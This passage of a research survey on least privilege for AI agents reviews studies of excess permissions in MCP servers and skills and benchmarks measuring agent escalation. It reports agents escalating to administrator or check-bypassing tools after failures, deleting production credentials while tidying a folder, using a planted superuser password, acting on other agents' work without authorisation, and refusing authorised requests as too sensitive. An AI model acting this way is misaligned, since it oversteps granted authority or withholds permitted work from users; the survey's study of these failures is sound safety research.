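The 81.5% figure could also be too high because Ma and colleagues left out queries that exist only at run time. Some database servers offer a general tool that runs whatever query the model writes. If the only fixed queries in such a server's code are reads, the comparison would put it in the reading class, even if people install it to make changes. Some of the 207 servers may therefore request permissions that their users need.

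Shared accounts complicate the measurement further. If a reporting server and a maintenance server share a database account, the account must have every permission that either one needs, and the login doesn't show which server sent a query. Some permissions are then excess for the reporting server but necessary for the maintenance server. An engineer can fix this by giving each server its own account or by checking which server sent each query, as Ma and colleagues' enforcement tool does.

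### What other MCP servers can reach

A much larger earlier study with a different aim, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), searched the code of 2,562 MCP applications for calls to four kinds of resource.

| Resource | Example of a call | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
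| Files | Reading or writing a file | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | Allocating memory directly | 25 | 1% |

These figures measure what servers can access, not whether they need that access. A server that fetches weather forecasts has to use the network, so its network call is no sign of a problem. The study also reports the largest totals for developer tools and for servers with few GitHub stars, but totals grow with the number of servers in a group, so they don't show that individual servers in these groups have more access than others.

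Android keeps a list of each app's permissions, but most MCP servers have no equivalent. They typically run directly on the user's machine with little isolation, so a local server can do almost anything the user's account can. A server that tells the time therefore has the same permissions as one that manages files, though it needs almost none of them.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with Android. Android provides permission checks for every app, but each MCP server's developer has to write their own. The paper found that 2,846 of the 6,137 servers it analysed (46.4%) either lacked an authorisation check or reused an earlier authorisation without establishing who was calling. If a user authorises one of these servers to use a company account for one agent, another agent that can reach the server may be able to use the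 account too. A list of an agent's granted permissions should therefore include whatever its servers can already do, even if a user authorised those actions for a different agent.

Servers also tend to offer more tools than their users need. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server has over 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most programs that run agents give users no easy way to allow only some of them. Parkinson and colleagues' example had about 40 tools, so the number presumably varies with the version or settings. Nearly all of these programs make tools added in a server update available to the agent without asking the user. The credential still limits what a new tool can do, but a broad token may already permit the tool's actions.

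The protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, which could help people pick out the dangerous tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) collected these labels for 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry. Developers had filled in the destructive label for 65.8% of the tools. But that label applies only to tools that aren't read-only, and only 12.9% of all the tools had a destructive label that applied. Just 3.1% had one that warned of a destructive operation. The labels reflect what developers believe or choose to say about their tools, and the researchers did not call any tools to check them.

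Reading a server's code has practical limits too. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a tool that searches code for risky operations and tried it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The search flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language it couldn't analyse. When they ran the servers in a sandbox and recorded their behaviour, they flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score despite having different flaws, so the recording may have captured what any JavaScript server does. The trial included no harmless servers to test this.

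### Excess actions in skills

Skills are harder to measure than MCP servers because they consist partly of written instructions. Wu and colleagues built SkillScope, a tool that handles both the instructions and the code. They collected 110,046 skills from public marketplaces and had 68,312 left after removing duplicates and unavailable ones.

1. It breaks the instructions and scripts down into actions, such as reading a file or sending a report, and records which action leads to which.
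2. A language model compares each action with the skill's stated purpose. It keeps as candidates the actions that seem out of place, along with any that might be necessary for one request but not for another.
3. For each candidate, a language model writes user requests that should lead an agent to perform it. If a request needs a document or a code repository, SkillScope creates a small artificial one.
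4. An agent carries out each request in an isolated environment, once with the original skill and once with the candidate action removed or disabled.
5. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the agent still did the job without it.

SkillScope found candidates in 8,328 skills (12.2%) and confirmed at least one unauthorised or unnecessary action in 6,590 (9.6%).

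Wu and colleagues judge each action against a user's request because a skill has no single task of its own. When they tried to repair skills by deleting the excess actions, agents completed only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks (58%). When they instead made each action conditional on the user's request, agents completed all 249. Some of the failures may have occurred because deleting an action can also break the code around it, but many of the actions that were excess for one request were probably necessary for another.

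The 9.6% is therefore the share of skills with an excess action for at least one of the requests SkillScope generated. Of its 16,743 requests, 7,033 (42%) triggered an excess action. An ordinary user would probably see this much less often, because SkillScope generated requests only for skills with suspicious actions and aimed each request at one of those actions.

SkillScope seems fairly accurate. In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, it found 95 of the 100 with excess actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 without. The researchers also checked 300 of the 6,590 confirmed skills by hand and estimated that 94% of all the confirmed skills did have excess actions. Wrongly flagging 6% of harmless skills at full scale would have produced around 4,000 false alarms, more than half of the 6,590, so the harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than most. The later check covered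 only skills that SkillScope had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many it missed.

In 5,092 of the 6,590 skills (77%), the excess came only from the written instructions. A tool like Stowaway, which reads only code, would have missed all of these.

SkillScope looks for unnecessary actions by an agent (U∖N in the earlier notation), whereas Ma and colleagues looked for permissions that a server requests but its code doesn't use. The figures of 9.6% and 81.5% therefore don't show that skills follow least privilege better than database servers do. A skill with no excess actions can still run in a session with many permissions it doesn't need.

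### Tool lists that restrict nothing

Skills have something that looks like an Android manifest. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the common format, lets a skill's author list tools that are "pre-approved to run" in a field called "allowed-tools". The field is optional and experimental.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared these lists with what skills can do. The study sampled 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, excluding the most popular skills and those nobody used. A language model read every file in each skill and inferred its capabilities. Half of the listings showed evidence of access to a shell, a tool that runs any command the user's account allows. The model also found evidence of reading files in 35%, writing files in 31%, network access in 31% and credential access in 13%.

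An agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, and Pandey and colleagues recorded shell use for only 518 of them, about one in twelve. The other skills may still need a shell, because one session follows only a few of a skill's possible paths. Some of the shell use in the 518 may also have come from the agent rather than the skill. For a smaller group, the researchers also ran the agent without the skill, and it used a shell every time.

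Few authors listed any tools. Of 6,061 listings with a readable header, where the list would appear, 770 (12.7%) had one. Among these 770:

- 457 (59%) left out something that the skill could do.
- 304 (39%) included something that the skill didn't seem to use.
- 157 made both errors, so they are in both groups above.
- 166 (22%) matched the skill.

Researchers mostly found that software on Android and in browsers requested too many permissions, whereas the more common error in agent tools and skills is listing too few. Pandey and colleagues attribute this difference to the consequences of an incorrect list.

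| Error in the list | Android app | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something it uses | The system blocks the call, so the feature fails | The agent can still use the tool, perhaps after asking the user |
| Includes something it doesn't use | The app works normally with a spare permission | The agent can use the extra tool without asking |

The author of a skill may never notice that the list leaves out a tool, because the agent has that tool anyway. Anthropic states in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that the field "does not restrict which tools are available". A user who wants to block a tool has to add a rule to the session's settings. Anthropic also notes that in its toolkit for building agents, a tool missing from the allowed list is still available to the agent.

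Listing too many permissions is arguably the worse error for a skill, since only that error changes what the agent can do without approval. An unnecessary shell entry could let the agent run commands it would otherwise need to ask about. It therefore makes sense to report an agent's granted permissions twice, once for what it can do alone and once including what it can do with approval. The two are the same in practice if the user approves everything.

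The 59% figure is less certain than the explanation. Something was missing from 88% of the lists on ClawHub but only 31% of those on skillsmp, so the combined figure depends heavily on the sample's nearly even split between the two. Skill authors tended to leave out shell and network access, but they also tended to make the familiar Android error of listing access they didn't need, in this case file reading. The comparison ignored credentials because the format has no checkable way to declare them.

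All these results come from a scanner built by Metano Labs, where three of the researchers work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. The sample is also small compared with the more than 2 million listings that *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) counted on SkillsMP alone, though many of those are probably near-duplicates because people often copy and modify each other's skills.

Better tool lists would not solve the problem by themselves. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a curated library of 163 skills for researchers, of which 100 list their tools, a much higher share than in the marketplaces. But 94 of those 100 lists include a shell. Even an accurate list could then reveal little about what the skill will do, because a shell can also read files, change them and connect to the network if the account allows it.

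### Measuring the session and its credentials

A skill is granted the permissions of its session, whatever the skill's own list contains. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined eleven coding agents and found that nine could load skills, and that six of those nine look for skills in the same standard folder. One copy of a skill can therefore run in several agents, and its excess permissions can differ in each because each agent has its own settings and accounts.

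*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that someone who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its loaded tools. Pandey and colleagues found 397 skill listings with access to both credentials and the network, which could let secrets leave the machine. A session without any of those skills can still have both kinds of access if one skill or server provides access to credentials and another provides the network connection. Assessing each component separately would miss this combination.

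The reporting agent shows how different the two approaches can be. Suppose its engineer replaces the general query function with an MCP server that has one tool, which fetches this week's orders. The server logs in to the database with the administrator's password, but its code performs only one read operation, so the agent can't do anything else through it. If the session also includes a shell, and the agent can read the settings file where the server's password is stored, the agent could use the password to connect to the database directly. All 20 database permissions would then be within its reachable authority. Neither the server's tool description nor the skill's list would reveal this.

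To measure an agent's excess permissions, one should therefore start from the session:

1. List every tool that the agent can call, including built-in tools and those from connected MCP servers.
2. Find the account or credential behind each tool, and list the operations it allows. For a shell, use the operating-system account that runs it, less anything that a sandbox blocks.
3. Combine these permissions and add whatever the agent could obtain by using them, such as passwords in files it can read.
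4. Work out which permissions the task needs, and subtract them from the total.

This inventory also includes default permissions, which nobody at the company chose. *Double Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reports that agents hosted on Google Cloud's Vertex AI had excessive permissions by default. Customers can avoid this by supplying their own service account with narrower permissions.

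Reading a tool's code helps least in the fourth step. A shell tool passes on whatever command the model writes, so judging by its code, it would appear to have no excess permissions, as the reporting agent's general query function did. The permissions needed have to be worked out from the task instead, for example with the removal test.

That test requires restrictions that the system enforces, and a skill's tool list doesn't provide them. Shi and colleagues used a sandbox to enforce restrictions for rule files, and an engineer could do the same for a skill. For an MCP server, the engineer could use a narrower credential.

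The results may also go out of date quickly. Of the 2,871 listings in Pandey and colleagues' study that depended on other software, 2,830 (99%) had at least one dependency without a fixed version. The code that an agent runs could therefore change after somebody inspects the skill, even if the skill's author changes nothing. A read-only database account would still prevent the new code from deleting a table.

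## Whether agents use permissions they do not need

The excess permissions in a session give an agent a latent capability, meaning what it could do with them but has not done. The old reporting script also has a latent capability but will never use it, whereas an agent might. The hypothesis that excess permissions matter more for agents depends partly on how often agents use theirs. Researchers began testing this directly in 2026, mostly by giving an agent several ways to do a task and recording whether it chose one with more power than the task needed.

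### Six tools for one job

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark they released in June. It has 544 scenarios from eight fields, including databases, healthcare and education. In each scenario the agent has three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege tools, and any one of the six can complete the task on its own. The researchers checked this with two AI models and then with human reviewers, and discarded scenarios that failed.

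In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The lower-privilege tools go through the student's adviser, the registrar or the course system. The higher-privilege tools force the enrolment through as an administrator, write directly to the database or edit a file on the server.

1. The agent reads the request and a neutral description of each tool, with no label for its privilege.
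2. The first time it calls any lower-privilege tool, it gets a temporary error that has nothing to do with permissions, such as a message that the service is briefly unavailable. A second call to the same tool succeeds.
3. Higher-privilege tools succeed at once.
4. The run stops when the agent finishes or gives up, or after five turns.

Yang and colleagues report two measures. The over-privileged tool use rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent calls a higher-privilege tool before trying every lower-privilege one. The pre-escalation exploration depth is the number of different lower-privilege tools the agent tries before its first higher-privilege call.

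Six of the eleven models had rates above 30%. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. Most models were more likely to use administrator powers or bypass a safety check than to act on more users or systems than necessary. Qwen3.5-397B's rate was 45.7% when the powerful tools bypassed checks and 13.1% when they had a wider scope.

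GPT-5.2 was more likely to choose a higher-privilege tool after lower-privilege tools had failed. Of the 53 scenarios in which it chose one, it did so first in 5, after one failure in 13, and after two failures in 35. The chance of escalating rose from 0.9% at the first choice (5 of 544) to at least 6.7% after two failures (35 of the remaining 526). The second rate is a minimum because some of those 526 runs ended before the agent tried a second tool.

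### Escalation that the main measure leaves out

In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models for *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*. They pointed out that the main measure does not count any escalation after the agent has tried all three lower-privilege tools, even though each would work on a second call, so they also counted every run with a higher-privilege call at any point.

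| Model | Original rate | Rate in the re-run | Any higher-privilege call in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
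| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5 | 9% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

(The whole-number rates are totals of Yang and colleagues' results by type of risk.)

Kimi K2.5 used a higher-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios. It looks fairly restrained on the main measure because it usually tried the other tools first. The tasks didn't need the higher-privilege tool, but using it may not be bad judgement, since the agent can't know that a second call would work, and an engineer might also look for another route after three services had failed.

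Agents seldom choose higher-privilege tools when nothing has failed. The five larger models in the re-run chose one first in 0.2% to 3.3% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues also ran two small Qwen models with every tool working, and the models used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. This fits the suggestion in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent may try whatever its session allows when the obvious approach fails.

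Claude's rate was low partly because it gave up in most scenarios. It tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. It completed only 19.9% of the tasks. If the reporting agent behaved this way, it would fail to produce the report, but many companies would prefer that to having it log in as administrator.

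The rates for individual models are not very stable. Llama's fell from 55.9% to 12.9% between the two studies, which differed in tool order and in how they ran the models. Developers have also replaced most of these models with newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-v3.2. The effect of failures is probably a better guide to current agents than any one model's percentage.

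### Choosing skills and tools in FORTIS

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, several of them newer, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. Each skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, from observing to bulk or administrative actions, but the model doesn't see these levels. In the first task, the model reads short descriptions of 20 skills and picks one for a request. In the second, it receives a skill with its full instructions and picks tools from a list of 56 or more.

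Models failed the skill task 35.5% to 52.7% of the time, nearly always by choosing a skill with too much privilege. In the tool task, they chose tools outside the permitted set in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. Newer or larger models weren't consistently more careful. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on the skill task and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both tasks, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on the skill task.

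Models failed the skill task far more often when the wording of the request hinted at a broader scope than necessary (75% to 87% of the time) than when it made the necessary scope clear (3% to 17%). Convenience had a similar effect on tool choice. Broader tools often need fewer details, such as the name of a particular folder, and models failed 75% to 98% of the time on requests designed to make this attractive.

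Some of these failures are debatable. If a request hints at a broad scope, a model that chooses a broad skill may have misread what the user wanted rather than ignored least privilege. The tool task also counts any tool outside a single reference set as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in the set. A task can have several minimal sets, so the reported range of 43.8% to 61.2% is probably too high.

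Both benchmarks tested Claude Sonnet 4.6. In ToolPrivBench, it used a higher-privilege tool too early in 2.6% of scenarios. In FORTIS, it failed 40.3% of skill choices and chose tools outside the permitted set in 56.0% of tool choices. An agent therefore doesn't have one rate of using excess permissions that applies to every job.

### When the instruction is to choose the smallest grant

Xu's experiment with six frontier models seems to contradict these results. For each of 285 Microsoft Graph tasks, the models chose from an unlabelled list of sufficient grants. Some grants were minimal, and others included permissions the task did not need. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

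The instructions explain most of the difference. Xu told the models to choose the grant with the least additional authority and gave them no other task. The default instructions in ToolPrivBench are only to choose the most appropriate tool, and the agent is trying to finish a task while its tools fail. Xu's experiment therefore tests whether a model can recognise a larger grant (a capability), while ToolPrivBench tests what a model tends to do during a task (a propensity), so a model can do well on Xu's test and badly on ToolPrivBench. Models rarely choose a powerful tool first in ToolPrivBench, which also suggests that most models can usually tell which tools are broader.

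The 99.0% figure overstates how careful the models were. In 22.1% of decisions, another grant on the list was at least as good as the chosen one on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. The chosen grant can still count as minimal if the better one allows even one operation that it does not. In 18.1% of decisions, the models chose a grant that allowed at least twice as many operations as the narrowest one on the list.

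Some of these mistakes came from a lack of information. In a separate run of 1,176 decisions, every grant on the list was minimal. The models picked the narrowest grant 54.6% of the time when they saw only the names of the permissions, and 79.9% of the time when Xu added the number of operations each grant allows. The share of picks that another option matched or beat on every measure fell from 32.3% to 12.9%.

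### Instructions and privilege labels

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether similar information would help in ToolPrivBench. They added a note to each tool's description giving its class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10, such as "administer, cost 9/10" for a higher-privilege tool. In other runs they used Yang and colleagues' instruction, which tells the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and, after a failure, to retry the tool or try others at the same privilege level. The agent could ignore both the notes and the instruction.

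| Model | No change | Labels | Instruction | Both | Completed without a higher-privilege tool, no change → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% → 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% | 11.8% → 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 69.1% → 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
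| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

The four middle columns show the main ToolPrivBench measure, and the last column shows how often the agent finished the job using only lower-privilege tools. The labels lowered the main measure on every model, though not measurably on Claude. But on most models they mainly delayed the agent's escalation to higher-privilege tools. On DeepSeek, the main measure fell from 18.6% to 5.7%, while the share of runs with a higher-privilege call at any point rose from 62.9% to 71.3%.

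Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish an article illustrate the difference. With nothing added, it tried one lower-privilege tool, got an error and switched to a higher-privilege one. With labels, it tried all three lower-privilege tools, got an error from each and then switched to the same higher-privilege tool. The main measure counts the first switch but not the second. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. The instruction's advice to retry helps partly because every tool in the benchmark recovers on the second call, which real services may not do.

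The effect depended on the labels' content, not just on the extra text. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced the labels with each tool's typical response time, no model improved meaningfully, and DeepSeek's rate rose to 30.7%. Two small models kept most of the benefit when the labels for 30% of the tools had random values. But the accurate labels separated lower-privilege from higher-privilege tools in every scenario, and real permissions are often harder to rank.

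Agents also make mistakes about who may ask for an action. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the requester had the authority to make them. With no information about authority, the models carried out both requests in 55% of pairs on average. When the models could see the session's permissions and the verified source of each document, the share of pairs in which they handled both requests correctly rose from 5.8% to 49%. But they still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests, and the most common reason they gave was that the data was sensitive.

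### Training agents to prefer lower privilege

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce its use of permissions it does not need. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after this kind of training, using a method called AgentAlign. A standard harmfulness score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% for Ministral-8B and from 41.9% to 6.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The over-privileged use rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for Ministral, and it rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for Qwen. A request to enrol a student is harmless, so training a model to spot harmful requests gives it no basis for rejecting any of the six tools.

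Yang and colleagues therefore trained models directly on tool choice. They first showed each model examples of good choices, then let it practise and rewarded the result. A model earned 1 point for completing a task with only lower-privilege tools and 0.3 for escalating after trying all of them, and lost 1 point for escalating earlier, before small adjustments for length and efficiency. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. The models kept at least 95.8% of their earlier scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool choice. The training scenarios did not overlap with the test, but they had the same design, including the failure on the first call, so the improvement may not carry over to other situations.

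In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (August 2026), Tu and Tu trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 tasks in which it ran real commands in isolated containers. Software checked each action before and after it ran for effects such as changing data, reading secrets or acting outside the environment, and penalised any that the task did not need. On 500 other tasks, training raised the share of runs that completed the task without using excess authority from 64.4% to 98.5%. The share that completed the task but used excess authority fell from 4.6% to 0.8%.

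On ToolPrivBench, the same training had no measurable effect, with rates of 45.2% before and 45.0% after. The trained model responded better to the least-privilege instruction, which brought its rate down to 37.9%. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them in the style of ToolPrivBench. The rate fell to 38.1% without the instruction and 26.7% with it. A model that learns restraint in one kind of task may not show it in another, so its developers have to train and test it on the failures they expect.

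The 98.5% is also somewhat inflated because Tu and Tu ran the full evaluation only on the best of the three versions of the model they trained. On a smaller test, that version scored 97.6% and the other two scored about 86%.

### Agents with real tools

ToolPrivBench's tools only return prewritten text, models in FORTIS name tools without running them, and SudoBench never executes a call. This makes the tests safe and easy to repeat, but real failures are less regular, and few real sessions offer three powerful substitutes for every task. Testing with real services takes much more work. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a system that connects agents to real MCP servers, one of which needs real cloud infrastructure.

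Coding agents are easier to test realistically because they can work on real files in a container. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products on 500 harmless tasks, for about 7,500 runs. They counted a run as overeager if the agent made changes or read sensitive data without the user's authorisation. In one task, where the user asked for a messy folder to be tidied, three of the four products deleted the only copy of some production credentials along with the temporary files.

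The agent needed permission to delete files in that folder, so a coarse list of permissions would have shown no excess. The excess would have appeared if the list had a separate permission for each file, and the same was true of Hardy's compiler.

Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, though its figures leave out runs that timed out. The difference in overeager runs is larger than any they found between models in the same product. How often an agent exceeds its task therefore depends heavily on the software around the model, and a rate measured for a model alone may not apply to a product built on it.

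These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a human reviewer agreed with only 76% of the overeager verdicts in a sample of 50 runs. All the disagreements came from one type of scenario. *SNARE (2026)*, a later benchmark, found this behaviour in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. Because it adapts its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, that figure does not indicate how often it happens in ordinary work.

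### Low rates over many decisions

These studies show that agents use unneeded permissions more often than fixed scripts, which never do. They don't show whether agents do so more often than people, because none of them gave the same tasks to employees. An employee who gets an error message may also log in as administrator to finish a report. But even if an agent were as careful as an employee with each decision, it could use unneeded permissions more times in total because it could make far more decisions.

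If the chance of using an excess permission is p at each decision, the expected number of uses in n decisions is n × p. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one use is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the reporting agent makes 20 database calls for each weekly report, or 1,040 a year, and 5% of them fail, which gives 52 failures a year. If the chance of use at each failure is 1.5%, the same as Claude's rate per scenario in the re-run, the expected number of uses a year is 0.78, and the chance of at least one is 54%. A company with a thousand such agents should expect about 780 uses a year.

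Those uses may not be spread evenly. If all the agents run on the same model and the database goes down, they all get the same error at once and may respond in the same way. Most of these uses would probably be harmless, since a higher-privilege tool can complete the task correctly. But if an agent made a mistake, the extra permission could let it do more damage.

Tests of a few hundred scenarios can't rule out rates that matter at this scale. With both the labels and the instruction, GPT-5.2 never used a higher-privilege tool too early in 544 scenarios, but at the 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as about 0.55%.

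## Separating the model's contribution from the permissions' contribution

Finding out how much harm comes from an agent's permissions and how much from its model requires an experiment that varies each separately and measures the harm itself, rather than how often the agent uses permissions it doesn't need.

### The crossed experiment

The simplest version runs two models with two sets of permissions, which gives four conditions.

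1. Choose the tasks and define harm for each one, such as deleting records that the task did not mention.
2. Choose two models and two permission sets. One set contains only what the tasks need, and the other is what the company would otherwise grant.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the prompts, the tool descriptions and the software that runs the model.
4. Run every task many times in all four conditions, restoring the system before each run.
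5. After each run, compare the system with its original state. Record whether the agent did harm, how severe the harm was and whether the agent completed the task.

The third step matters because small changes around a model can have large effects. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the same model could be more than four times less safe when run with different software. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) gave agents a tool that they could use on another agent's work without authorisation. With the same task and permissions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20 of 52 runs without a description of the payoff and in all 52 with one.

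Researchers also need to check whether the agent can use the minimal permission set to gain further permissions. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted a superuser's password in a table that agents on restricted accounts could read. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 runs, so the restricted accounts did not always confine agents to the permissions they were given.

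Recording how many tasks a model completes helps distinguish safety from incompetence, because a model that can't write a valid command can't do much damage. On three of the nine database systems in Kaya and colleagues' study, the models completed only 8% to 26% of ordinary tasks.

### Splitting the increase in harm

Suppose the experiment gives these harm rates, which are invented:

| | Minimal permissions | Broad permissions |
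|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 6% |
| Strong model | 2% | 30% |

Going from the weak model with minimal permissions to the strong model with broad ones raises the harm rate by 29 percentage points. This increase has three parts:

- Permissions alone: 6 − 1 = 5 points
- Model alone: 2 − 1 = 1 point
- The combination: 29 − 5 − 1 = 23 points

Statisticians call the third part the interaction. It might arise because the weak model rarely manages to use an administrator's powers and the strong model often does. Those 23 points require both the stronger model and the extra permissions, so any rule for dividing them between the two is a convention.

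One such rule is the Shapley value, from game theory. It adds the contributors one at a time, measures how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order.

| Order of changes | Permissions | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions first | 5 | 24 |
| Model first | 28 | 1 |
| Average | 16.5 | 12.5 |

With two contributors, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them. It also equals the "main effect" in a crossed experiment, which is the average effect of changing one factor across all settings of the others. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses main effects to find which part of a harmful request determines whether an agent acts on it. With three or more factors, the two methods can give different results, because the Shapley value gives more weight than the main effect does to cases where a factor is added first or last.

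### Why there is no single percentage

Permissions account for 16.5 of the 29 points, or 57%, by the Shapley value. Their share, calculated from the same four harm rates, is 17% if the permissions change first and 97% if they change last.

The share attributed to permissions also depends on the scale. Broad permissions multiply the weak model's harm rate by 6 and the strong model's by 15, while switching to the strong model multiplies the rate by 2 under narrow permissions and by 5 under broad ones. Averaging these multipliers over both orders on a logarithmic scale attributes 66% of the increase to permissions, instead of 57%. A different weak model would change the percentages again. Anyone who reports the share of an agent's danger that permissions cause should therefore name the models, the permission sets, the scale and the splitting rule, or preferably publish the four rates.

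Most practical decisions don't need a share, because each one depends on a comparison between two of the conditions.

| Decision | Comparison | Change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the strong model's permissions | 30% to 2% | −28 points |
| Go back to the weak model but keep broad permissions | 30% to 6% | −24 points |
| Upgrade a weak model that has broad permissions | 6% to 30% | +24 points |
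| Upgrade a weak model that has minimal permissions | 1% to 2% | +1 point |
| Give a weak model broad permissions | 1% to 6% | +5 points |

In every hundred runs of the strong model with broad permissions, 30 are harmful. Narrowing the permissions would prevent 28 of these, and going back to the weak model would prevent 24. These add up to 52, more than the 30 harmful runs, because either change would prevent many of the same ones. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing a bill, for example between the team that chose the model and the team that set up the account.

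The permissions' contribution can also depend on how severe the harm is. If a harmful run does ten times as much damage with broad permissions as with narrow ones, because the agent can delete whole tables rather than a few rows, narrowing the strong model's permissions cuts the harm rate by 93% but the expected damage by more than 99%.

The model's contribution also mixes capability with propensity. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that coding models with similar competence could differ markedly in safety, so the one-point difference between the two models under minimal permissions could reflect greater ability, less restraint, or some of both. Separating ability from restraint would require a third model that matches one of the first two in ability but not in restraint.

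### How many runs the experiment needs

If the true harm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n when n is large. An experimenter who sees no harm in 300 runs can rule out a rate above 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 0.5%. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, no model used the tool on another agent's work when the prompt did not list that action, but each of these conditions had 52 runs, so the true rate in any one of them could still be nearly 6%.

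Comparing two low rates takes many more runs. Telling 1% from 2% requires about 2,300 runs in each condition, while telling 6% from 30% requires only about 40, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 100 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the 23-point interaction would extend from about 12 to 34 points. A small experiment can therefore show that a strong model and broad permissions are a bad combination, but not how safe the strong model is once its permissions are narrowed, which a company that has already narrowed them would want to know.

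These formulas assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of one task usually aren't. Kaya and colleagues ran agents with broad permissions 432 times on each database system, covering 12 tasks in three wordings each. Repeating a run with another random seed gave the same outcome 94% to 96% of the time, and the three wordings also gave similar results. On one system, Apache Cassandra, agents caused no permanent loss of protected rows. This would rule out a loss rate above 0.7% if all 432 runs were independent, but only a rate above 22% if there were just 12 independent observations.

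Adding tasks helps more than repeating the same ones. The uncertainty intervals should also reflect this. *AgentS4D* (2026), for example, has 328 test cases based on 76 tasks and calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks.

An explanation for a zero result can be better evidence than more runs. Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table, which explains why the losses were reversible. An experimenter can also test a permission without a model by having a script attempt the forbidden operation. Kaya and colleagues did this with a library of standard mistakes. On the three systems with user accounts, the least-privilege account prevented the damage from every dropped table, but from only a quarter of mass deletions and no mass updates.

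### Studies that varied both

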